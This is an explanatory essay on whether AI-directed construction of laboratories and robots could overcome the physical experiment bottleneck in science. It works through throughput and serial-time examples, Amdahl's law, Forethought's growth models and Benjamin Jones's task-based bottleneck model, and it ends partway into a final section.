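# Can AI get past the experiment bottleneck by building more laboratories and robots?

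## What the experiment bottleneck is and what laboratory capacity consists of

Much of science and engineering advances through physical experiments. After someone has an idea for a drug, an alloy or a battery, someone has to make it and measure what it does. An experiment bottleneck exists when researchers have more ideas than they can test, so progress depends on how many experiments their laboratories can run and how long each one takes. Artificial intelligence has made the bottleneck worse, because AI systems now generate hypotheses and designs much faster than laboratories can test them. One proposed solution is for AI systems to direct the construction of many more laboratories, robots and instruments, so that far more experiments can run at once.

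Mathematics does not have this constraint, because a computer can check a formal proof written in the language Lean without a physical experiment. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that where checking takes very little time or money, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

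The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI research agent, and within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's unpublished one ranked first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Co-Scientist had produced a hypothesis, and people could be confident it was the right one because the team had already done the laboratory work.

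Some survey evidence suggests that this pattern is spreading. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The study recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many heavy AI users.

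Suppose a team wants a ceramic for a new kind of battery, and an AI system writes 200 candidate recipes in an hour. Each recipe takes four days to make and test: a day to weigh, mix and press the powders, two days in a furnace, and a day to measure how well the finished pellet conducts. The team can process one recipe at a time, so the 200 recipes take 800 days. If a chemist would have needed a month to write the same list, the AI system shortens the project from about 830 days to 800, a saving of under 4 percent, and a faster system could save at most another hour.

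Blekhman makes the same calculation for biomedicine in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the argument is weaker in fields where thinking takes a larger share of the time. It also leaves out that a better designer could put the winning recipe near the top of the list, so that the team never has to test most of the 200.

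Economists call inputs that need one another in this way complements. More of one helps little while another is scarce. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. Similarly, the battery project gains little from more recipes while furnace time is scarce.

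### Throughput and serial time

The obvious remedy is more furnaces. How much they help depends on which of two quantities is holding the project up.

Experimental throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. The team's single laboratory has a throughput of 7.5 recipes per 30-day month. Serial time is how long a chain of experiments takes when each must wait for the result of the one before, even if capacity is unlimited. The team can test the 200 recipes above in any order, but in a second project, a chain of ten experiments, nobody can plan the next experiment without seeing the result of the last.

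| Laboratories | Results per month | Time for 200 independent recipes | Time for a chain of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 800 days | 40 days |
| 2 | 15 | 400 days | 40 days |
| 20 | 150 | 40 days | 40 days |
| 200 | 1,500 | 4 days | 40 days |

Doubling the laboratories doubles the results per month and halves the wait for the independent recipes, but the chain takes 40 days no matter how many laboratories the team builds.

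If a project needs N experiments, laboratories can run q experiments per day, and the longest chain of dependent experiments has R rounds of d days each, the project takes at least N/q days or R × d days, whichever is longer. New laboratories raise q. Once N/q falls below R × d, adding more doesn't speed up that project, although it still lets other projects run at the same time.

Few real chains are as rigid as the one in the table, and spare laboratory capacity can sometimes reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. Suppose the team has chosen a recipe and wants the best furnace temperature within a range of 1,024 degrees, and each four-day test shows whether the temperature was too high or too low. With one laboratory, the sensible method is to halve the range each time, which takes ten rounds, or 40 days. Three laboratories can test three temperatures at once and cut the range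 to a quarter per round, so they need five rounds, or 20 days. Thirty-one laboratories need two rounds, and 1,023 could test every dividing point at once and finish in four days. The number of laboratories needed rises steeply, since going from 40 days to 20 takes three times as many and going from 8 days to 4 takes 33 times as many. This method also works only where the team can list the options in advance. It fails where the second experiment uses the physical product of the first. Extra cages would not speed up breeding mice over several generations, for example, because each generation must be born before it can produce the next.

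A study of real alloys, *Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods* (2024), compared ways of searching 1,000 possible alloys for the best compromises among three properties. Testing one alloy took two weeks, and testing a batch of 20 took six. Over a year, one-at-a-time testing yields 26 results and 26 chances to learn from them and change course, while batch testing yields roughly 170 results but fewer than nine such chances. The batch method came out well ahead in the modeled comparison, partly because one-at-a-time searches tended to get stuck on alloys that beat their near neighbors but were not the best overall. One-at-a-time testing could easily do better on a problem with fewer options and a longer chain of reasoning.

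Throughput also counts all results equally, though some are more useful than others. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that automated laboratories should be judged by how much they speed up learning rather than by how many experiments they run. A laboratory that runs 1,500 badly chosen tests a month has high throughput, but its owners may learn very little from them.

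### What a laboratory needs

Laboratory capacity is the stock of things that make experiments possible. It includes a building, usually one with special ventilation, drainage and waste handling, and with enough electrical power to run furnaces and freezers day and night. It also includes instruments, technicians or robots to operate them, and reagents, which are the chemicals, cells and other materials that experiments use up. Many kinds of work also need permits. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes the AI Science Foundry at Carnegie Mellon University, which has 60,000 square feet of laboratory space built around robots, with more than 80 major instruments under one software platform.

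The buildings, instruments and robots are physical capital, meaning long-lived structures and equipment used in production. Reagents are not, since each experiment uses them up. Any plan to expand therefore also needs a continuing supply of reagents, because even a fully equipped laboratory stops when one chemical runs out.

Each of these items has a lead time, the wait between ordering it and having it ready for use. The laboratory can open only when the last item is ready. If a building takes 18 months, a microscope 12 and a permit 24, and work on all three starts on the same day, the laboratory opens in month 24, and paying extra to get the microscope sooner would not change that. Blekhman lists many such waits in biomedicine. Reagents and specialized instruments have lead times, and shared facilities have waiting lists. Studies on people or animals need ethics approval, work with pathogens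 needs biosafety approval, and universities exchange samples only after their lawyers agree on terms. Several of these would hold up a laboratory full of robots too.

Money and organization can reduce some of the waiting. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform was the AI that designs drugs. The company had also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. Judging by the company's description, these changes removed queues between steps. The steps themselves are harder to shorten because, as Google DeepMind notes, cells still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

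### Self-driving laboratories and doubling times

Two more terms describe how capacity might grow without a matching number of trained people.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, and robots carry it out and measure the result. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same definition, with machine learning making the choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the work as a cycle in which the system represents the knowledge gathered so far, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol that machines can execute, and runs it. The result then informs the next selection. In the battery project, software would pick a recipe, a robotic arm would weigh and press the powders and load the furnace, and a probe would measure the pellet and send the number back to the software.

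Such a laboratory could raise throughput by working through nights and weekends, and cut serial time by not leaving finished pellets on a bench until Monday. The four-day test might shrink to a little over two days, but not below two, because the furnace step takes two days whether a person or a robot loads it. Existing machines are also limited to narrow tasks. Coley calls the best of them "fenced-in explorers", quick and reliable inside a search space set by their designers. Mistakes are more serious than in software, since a wrong command can break an instrument or waste a scarce material.

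Physical capital can make more physical capital. Machine tools make robots, and robots could assemble machine tools. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how automated industry might grow. At that rate, the number roughly triples in a decade. If it doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Most of the disagreement over how much laboratory capacity AI could add is about which doubling time is closer to the truth, and whether instruments, reagents and permits would keep pace with the robots.

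### The proposal

The idea of building past the bottleneck has three steps, which could overlap in practice.

First, AI systems plan the experiments and interpret the results, while existing laboratories do the physical work. Amodei describes an AI that acts as a biologist, not just a tool for analyzing data. It would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist instructs graduate students. This step makes better use of existing laboratory capacity but doesn't add any.

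Second, AI systems direct people in building and running new laboratories. Forethought imagines manual workers carrying phones or other sensors so that an AI can watch them work, advise each of them in real time, and coordinate large projects across many sites. In laboratories, this would let people with little scientific training build the facilities and carry out the experiments. Capacity then grows, but only as fast as the supply of workers, equipment and permissions allows.

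Third, robots take over both the bench work and the construction. Forethought describes a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make other parts, that can together reproduce everything in the set, so no single robot would need to copy itself. If the factories can do this, the result could be an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and also build laboratories.

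The third step is awkwardly circular. Forethought expects that progress in some technologies will not speed up until the industrial expansion is under way, because the experiments need infrastructure that the expansion will provide. But the robots and factories that drive the expansion are technologies too, and improving them also takes physical testing. The buildout therefore has to start with machines that are already good enough, or that existing laboratories can make good enough.

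This leads to three views of the proposal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the "build more" view. It argues that scarce equipment and slow experiments would hold back progress, but that abundant AI labor would create strong incentives to invest in more equipment and experiments, using human workers first and robots later. Jones (2025) gives a formal model of the "bottlenecks remain" view in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In that model, the research tasks that machines still do poorly can limit overall progress, however good machines become at the rest. Amodei comes closest to an "experiment better" view, in which a few new methods and measuring tools drive most progress in biology, and more intelligence could lead to them sooner without a vast increase in laboratory space.

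## The view that AI could build its way past the bottleneck

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse present the most ambitious version of the "build more" view in a March 2025 paper from Forethought. They expect that once AI systems together match the thinking of all human researchers, the world would get as much new technology within ten years as the next hundred years would have brought at the usual pace. They accept that experiments and equipment would slow this down, but they think the growth in thinking would more than make up for it.

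### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. This faster growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as the roughly ten million human researchers, total effort grows at close to the AI rate.

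Progress does not rise in proportion to effort, so they use a formula from growth economics with two kinds of diminishing returns:

g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the yearly rate of technological progress, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times the effort at the same time gives only about 30 times the progress. The exponent 2.4 accounts for the easy ideas running out, so each time technology doubles, the same effort produces progress about a fifth as fast.

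If effort grows 4 percent a year, the formula eventually gives steady progress of 1.25 percent a year. To get ten times that rate for a decade, effort has to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40 percent a year, reaching about 620 times its starting level. If effort instead grows at a constant rate throughout, it has to double every year, which multiplies it about 1,000-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this rounder figure from then on.

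They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train new models has stopped growing for lack of electricity, AI does not speed up its own development, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent. Research effort still grows fivefold a year. They put the total over ten years at ten-billion-fold, which looks like a slip, since fivefold annual growth comes to about ten-million-fold over ten years, the figure in Forethought's own table for the scenario. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times more than the formula requires. In their aggressive scenario, where AI speeds up its own development, the total is a hundred-trillion-fold.

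### From thinking to experiments

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it leaves out the physical work of experimenting, waits that nobody can shorten, and equipment such as pilot plants. To allow for the scarcity of these complements to thinking, they raise their estimate of the growth in thinking needed from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even ten-million-fold growth would be 1,000 times more than that.

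They give two reasons why the physical limits would not be more of a constraint. First, thinking would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best possible experiments and analyzing the results. Second, they expect investment in equipment and experiments. People would initially move into running experiments, often many at once and perhaps managed by AI systems, and robots would take over later.

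This order makes sense because skilled manual labor would be scarce. An AI that takes over a chemist's analysis can't do the physical lab work, but it gives the chemist more time to do it. Robots with a chemist's dexterity would still have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how many more experiments would result from shifting chemists to lab work.

### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar look at the physical side more closely in a May 2025 note from Forethought. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They expect physical production to grow in three stages.

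AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs only better software. Documents and screen recordings give AI systems plenty of examples of office work to learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. So for a while AI would direct people, who would do the physical work. This arrangement could spread quickly, depending on regulation and how readily workers adapt. It would bring little further improvement once people were working about as efficiently as people can.

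Demand for still more physical work would then draw investment into autonomous robot factories. Robots would replace people task by task, and many of the early ones would be human-shaped, because today's equipment is designed for human workers. Once robots could do every job involved in making robots, a shortage of human labour would no longer limit growth. Growth would still be slower than in software, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but needs years to make millions of robots after perfecting the design. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that the number of robots might at first double in about a year.

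The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of other things. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster still because small things take less time to make. Bacteria copy themselves faster than large organisms do, and small objects have more surface area relative to their weight, which helps them absorb materials. In a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing. This stage is by far the most speculative of the three. Living cells assemble proteins in a comparable way, but no engineer has built a general-purpose machine that works like this.

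MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the case for accelerating growth from robot factories is "really strong". Two automated factories make twice as much as one. If they also make AI systems that improve the next factories even slightly, each round of growth is faster than the last. By contrast, he said, Davidson gives only even odds that AI software could keep speeding up its own improvement.

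### The tenfold estimate

AI-directed human labour is the stage that matters soonest for laboratories, because it doesn't require better robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply factors of 2, 3 and 2 to get 12, then round down to 10.

AI coaching would make workers about twice as productive by bringing everyone up to the level of the best. Labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, a twofold range, and two studies of output suggest that the best worker in a thousand or so produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average.

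Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-run firms would add a factor of about 3. They draw on three papers about productivity differences between firms, which imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They stop at two standard deviations because a firm's productivity depends partly on its equipment, which AI advice would improve only slowly.

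The final factor of 2 comes from office workers moving into manual work after AI takes over their jobs. Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for this figure and write only that it "could easily be another 2X". The manual workforce can double this way only if there are at least as many office workers as manual workers and nearly all of them switch.

The first two gains may also overlap. If the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, multiplying the two gains counts some of the benefit twice. Pay is also a rough guide to output, since it depends partly on where people live and how well they can bargain. But AI might find better ways of working than the best workers use now, which is one reason Davidson and Hadshar give for rounding their factors up.

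A bigger problem here is that none of this evidence comes from laboratories. In the battery laboratory of the previous section, technicians who worked twice as fast would shorten the four-day test by only one day, because the furnace takes two of the four. Better scheduling would help more. If the team loaded a new recipe whenever the furnace came free, it would get a result every two days, doubling throughput from 7.5 recipes a month to 15. After that, neither faster technicians nor more of them would add anything, because the furnace would always be in use. The three improvements that multiply to 12 in the estimate would together only double this laboratory's throughput.

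Davidson and Hadshar could fairly answer that their tenfold gain covers physical production in general, including furnaces, so the laboratory could buy more of them. That would work, but gradually. Suppose furnaces last ten years and manufacturers replace a tenth of them each year. If manufacturers made ten times as many, the number in use would nearly double in the first year but take ten years to reach ten times the original number. Laboratory capacity could grow greatly this way if the gain extended to the makers of specialized equipment.

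### How far thinking can replace equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse did not calculate their factor of 10 for physical limits. They introduce it with the words "let's assume". A footnote in Forethought's paper does sketch a possible basis for it, by splitting research effort into thinking (C) and physical inputs (P), meaning manual labour and equipment:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs stay fixed, raising S a thousandfold takes about a 19,000-fold increase in thinking, nearly twice what MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. If physical inputs grow tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest they might, the required increase falls to about 7,000-fold. So the factor of 10 is about right if the formula is correct. However, the result is very sensitive to the 0.7.

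| Weight on thinking | Physical inputs | Growth in thinking needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | play no part | 1,000-fold |
| 0.7 | grow tenfold | 7,000-fold |
| 0.7 | fixed | 19,000-fold |
| 0.5 | fixed | 1 million-fold |
| 0.4 | fixed | 32 million-fold |
| 0.3 | fixed | 10 billion-fold |

If thinking grows ten-million-fold, the argument holds as long as the weight stays above about 0.43. The slip matters here because ten-billion-fold growth would lower that threshold to 0.3.

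The 0.7 figure may be too high, because spending on research labour includes the wages of technicians, and much of their work is physical. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, raised a version of this objection, saying that some people would credit progress to the hard work of pipetting more than to theorizing. MacAskill replied that this didn't match his impression, and that labour accounts for about 80 percent of research and development and capital for 20 percent. But those figures don't show how much of the labour is physical, which was the point of the objection. A better answer, given in the footnote, is that AI could take over some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending, which would raise the weight again.

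The shape of the formula matters even more than the weight, because it allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of equipment. In the battery laboratory, better thinking can pick more promising recipes, but it can't get more than 15 results a month out of one furnace. Economists who include such a limit reach much more modest conclusions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model one such limit themselves, in a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell. They suppose that a growing population of AI researchers does the work that can run in parallel first, so the remaining work increasingly consists of experiments that have to wait for one another. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort gives technological progress of 19.6 percent a year, about 13 times a normal rate of 1.5 percent, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They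 concede that on this model the case "no longer seems clear". Even a ten-billion-fold increase would only bring the speedup to about 18 times.

### Average progress and particular technologies

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make an argument that does not depend on replacing equipment. They treat overall progress as an average across fields, so it can be fast when some fields are slow. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics stalled, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. Fields that depend on experiments could also advance through theory, simulation and new analysis of old data.

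They do expect those fields to move more slowly. In the interview, MacAskill said that AI might invent thousands of new drugs that would still need human trials, and that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. They think a fixed lag of a few years between AI effort and the resulting technology would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

Forethought's paper acknowledges in another footnote that changes in spending also complicate averages. When a field becomes far more productive, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, so its progress counts for less in the total. Farming has become enormously more productive and now makes up under 1 percent of the American economy. The same could happen to mathematics, and MacAskill told Wiblin he was unsure how much the world would change even if AI worked out all of it.

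The reply about averages doesn't settle the question of the experiment bottleneck. Software and mathematics could bring the average up to a century's worth of progress without anyone opening a new laboratory, and a person waiting for a particular drug or battery would be no better off. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. But it points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard specific technologies would be to build, even with a vast supply of AI workers.

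Epoch AI suggests picking one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. It could name only one public example, Damon Binder's study of a solar power system that robots could build. A similar study of laboratories would have to state how many furnaces, microscopes and trained technicians the AI systems start with, and how soon they could get more.

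## The view that bottlenecks would remain however capable the AI

In Forethought's formula, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, published a model without this assumption in September 2025. In his model, even infinitely capable machines speed up research only by a limited amount, which depends mainly on how much of the work people and ordinary equipment still do.

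### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, preparing samples, running instruments and analyzing data. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the others. A machine here can be an AI system, but it can also be a microscope, a centrifuge or a particle accelerator. He writes the rate of progress as

progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

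Z measures whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the capacity of a battery. Each task has its own r, the amount of that task the team gets done, which equals the number of people or machines assigned to it multiplied by their productivity. The constant ζ (zeta) sets the scale, and φ (phi) determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do, and M is an average of their productivity at those tasks.

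The most important symbol is θ (theta), the strength of the bottlenecks, because it determines what kind of average the formula takes. Suppose half the tasks become a million times more productive and the other half don't change.

| θ | Kind of average | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic (the ordinary average) | about 500,000-fold |
| 0 | geometric | 1,000-fold |
| −0.5 | between geometric and harmonic | about fourfold |
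| −1 | harmonic | about twofold |
| minus infinity | the lowest value | none |

Forethought's formula corresponds to θ = 0, where the overall gain keeps growing as long as one input does. When θ is below zero, the gain has a ceiling, and Jones assumes this is the case for research. His example is a rocket with a thousand parts and no engine, which won't fly however good the other parts are. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," he said in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve.

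### Amdahl's law

At θ = −1 the model takes the same kind of average as Amdahl's law, the rule behind Blekhman's 5 percent example. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows, f/S approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f). In the battery laboratory, handwork takes two days of the four-day test, so f is one half and the speedup can't exceed twofold. The overall speed is a harmonic average because the times of the parts add up. If the two halves of a job run at speeds a and b, the job takes ½/a + ½/b, and its overall speed is 1 divided by that sum.

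The engineer Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. If AI could speed up 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, even a perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because someone would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests and convince regulators. For pure mathematics Duraisamy suggests 90 percent, which would limit the speedup to ten times. These shares are guesses, and when the share is high, a small error changes the limit a great deal. A share of 99 percent would raise the limit to 100 times, and a share of 100 percent would remove it.

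### How much faster research could get

Labor takes about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machine share at one third. With θ = −1, infinitely productive machines would then multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, because a third of the work disappears. The laboratory could also move the third of its budget that went to machine tasks to the tasks that people do. It would then spend 1.5 times as much on those tasks, which brings the total gain to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

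This assumes that every task machines do becomes infinitely productive, including the work of the centrifuges. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the multiple falls to 1.44. Jones doesn't dismiss a gain of that size, which would lift productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. Over 150 years, living standards would rise about 50-fold, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate.

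Bigger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula with θ = −1 to show how many times faster progress would be for a given research budget. Machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Human tasks AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
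| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 225 | no limit |

In this table, the gains soon flatten out as AI gets smarter (moving right) but keep increasing as it becomes able to do a wider range of tasks (moving down). Jones calculates that a tenfold speedup is out of reach until AI takes over roughly half of human research tasks. At 60 percent, it would require machines 100 times as productive as today's, while at 80 percent, machines ten times as productive would be enough. So a data center full of geniuses could not achieve a tenfold speedup in any field where more than half of the human work must be done outside a computer.

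The ceiling of 225 in the table assumes that physical equipment such as furnaces and microscopes also becomes infinitely productive. If AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks, but half of all machine tasks are physical and stay as productive per dollar as machines are today, the machine average M in Jones's formula can rise at most fourfold. The ceiling then drops to about 7, which is probably more accurate for a field that depends on laboratories.

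### How good the estimate of θ is

These ceilings all depend on θ. If θ is −0.5, a value Jones also considers, the ceiling of 2.25 rises to 3.4, the ceiling of 4 to 8, and the ceiling of 225 to 3,375.

The figure of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They examined how results varied with the people who did the research, separately for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

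The study is good evidence that researchers on a team need one another, but weaker evidence about laboratories, because it varied the people and not the machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and says the same principles apply. They may, but when a weak colleague holds back a strong chemist, the colleague can learn or someone else on the team can do part of the work. An AI system waiting for a furnace has no such alternative, so the true θ for equipment could be even lower than −1.

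Jones also offers a historical test. If bottlenecks were weak, progress should have exploded whenever a machine became vastly better than people at some important research task. Statistical software can do a calculation in a minute that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but economics research hasn't sped up to match. Computing power per dollar has grown about 10^17-fold in five decades, while productivity across the American economy has roughly tripled. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's paper, found something similar in particle physics, where computers transformed some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people.

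The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes the case for weaker bottlenecks in AI research, where the scarce input is computing power. It points out that economists often estimate θ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, then apply the result to changes of many orders of magnitude. The data also cover extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever they have plenty of. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff is crowded at first, but its managers later find ways to use the extra workers.

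Reorganizing would help laboratories too. The battery team could redesign its furnace runs so that each one tests several recipes. But another of the post's main arguments doesn't apply to laboratories. When AI algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, so the scarce input grows along with the thinking. Better software doesn't give a furnace more hours to run each day. I think −1 is a reasonable guess for a laboratory organized as it is now, but nobody has the data for one designed from the start around abundant AI. Jones proposes getting them by experimentally varying the inputs to a research task and measuring how the output changes.

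### What the model implies for building

Jones's ceilings all apply to a fixed research budget. If prices stay the same, progress in his model rises in proportion to the budget. Ten times the money buys ten times the furnaces, technicians and computing, and makes progress ten times as fast, on top of whatever AI adds. The model therefore supports building more laboratories rather than relying on thinking alone.

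The condition about prices is a strong assumption. Jones defends it by arguing that research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so research budgets hardly affect the prices of labor and equipment. But a tenfold expansion would take research to about 30 percent of today's economy. Laboratories would then bid against one another, and against everyone else, for the same builders, technicians and instruments.

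A shortage of one item can make research much more expensive, even if that item is a small part of the budget. Suppose a specialized instrument takes up a tenth of a laboratory's budget and its price rises 25-fold. With θ = −1, the cost of a given amount of research roughly doubles, even after the laboratory economizes on the instrument as well as it can. The tenfold budget then buys only about five times as much research.

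Parallel teams also duplicate one another's work, which Jones's model leaves out. Suppose ten companies want the same battery ceramic, and each secretly tests 20 of the 200 candidate recipes, chosen at random. Their 200 tests cover only about 130 different recipes. If ten more companies join, the 400 tests cover about 176, so doubling the number of laboratories adds just 35 percent to the recipes tested. The overlap could be worse if all the companies ask the same AI system for the 20 most promising recipes. One AI planner could eliminate the overlap by giving each company a different list, but the companies would have to share their plans. Some repetition is still useful, since experiments fail and surprising results need checking.

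It is uncertain how much research effort is lost to duplication in practice. Forethought's exponent of 0.75 implies that five times the research effort gives about 3.3 times the progress. A commenter on the post about computing bottlenecks guesses that the loss is larger in AI research. The commenter suggests that the labor devoted to frontier AI grew 1,000-fold or more in 13 years, but that the effective amount grew only about 100-fold after adjusting for quality and the difficulty of working in parallel.

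Ideas also tend to get harder to find, a point economists usually trace to a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Charles Jones (2025), a Stanford economist and coauthor of that paper, describes economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. Research productivity has been falling, so effort has had to keep rising to hold growth at about 2 percent a year. Benjamin Jones represents this tendency in his model with the parameter φ. He cites Bloom's paper as evidence that φ is below 1, both for the economy as a whole and for computer chips, which means that a burst of extra research raises the growth rate more at first than it does later.

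Forethought's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Assume that rising prices reduce the tenfold budget to an effective fivefold one, that duplication reduces it further to 3.3-fold, and that AI contributes nothing. Technology would then improve by 4.2 percent a year at first, compared with 1.25 percent normally. The rate would fall to about 2.6 percent after ten years and eventually return to 1.25 percent. The first decade would bring about 26 years' worth of ordinary progress.

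That is a large gain, but well short of a century of progress in a decade. To hold the rate at 4.2 percent, research effort would have to grow about 13 percent a year, doubling every five or six years. The stock of laboratories would therefore have to keep growing after the first round of construction, about as fast as the world's stock of robots has grown recently, and considerably faster for anything like Forethought's scenario.

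Benjamin Jones expects bottlenecks to reappear when progress in separate fields combines into progress for the whole economy, because slow fields carry the most weight at that level too. This counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that fast fields could make up for slow ones. Jones gives the example of human health, where a cure for heart disease adds fewer years of life than it might because the patient can still die of cancer or dementia.

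### Institutions and their pace

Some slow steps in research have little to do with equipment. Blekhman notes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if the application succeeds. Recruiting volunteers for a clinical study takes years, as does training a scientist to work independently. Revising a paper for publication can also take years, and finding scientists willing to review it now takes months.

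Blekhman compares AI with office computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains took more than a decade, arriving in the late 1990s only after firms had retrained their staff and redesigned their work around computers. Blekhman expects science to follow the same course or a slower one, and would change its institutions first, because funding a proposal within four weeks, for example, would save far more time than analyzing a dataset ten times faster.

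A company with enough money could avoid several of these delays. If it pays for its own laboratories, it doesn't need a grant, and it can act on a result without waiting for a journal to publish it. Visas and years of training matter less if robots or AI-guided technicians do the bench work. Ethics approval and patient recruitment are harder to avoid, because they involve people outside the company who can refuse. Except in medicine, Blekhman's list therefore describes universities better than it would describe a company building its own laboratories.

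Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on those abilities. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their example is drug development, where AI may well speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

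They think finding the bottleneck should lead to work on removing it, and they ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer and how regulators might change their procedures. Their article announces a new research organization and sets out its agenda, so it states the claim about organizational change without measuring it. Solow's computers are some evidence for the claim, but in that case existing firms had to change their habits, and an AI-directed buildout could consist largely of new organizations. Capable, the startup with veterinarians on standby, designed its procedures from scratch.

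### If robots took over the remaining tasks

Jones's ceilings exist because people keep some of the tasks. The obvious reply is that AI would soon take over the tasks done on a computer and robots would take over the rest. Research would then be in the bottom row of the table, where there is no limit.

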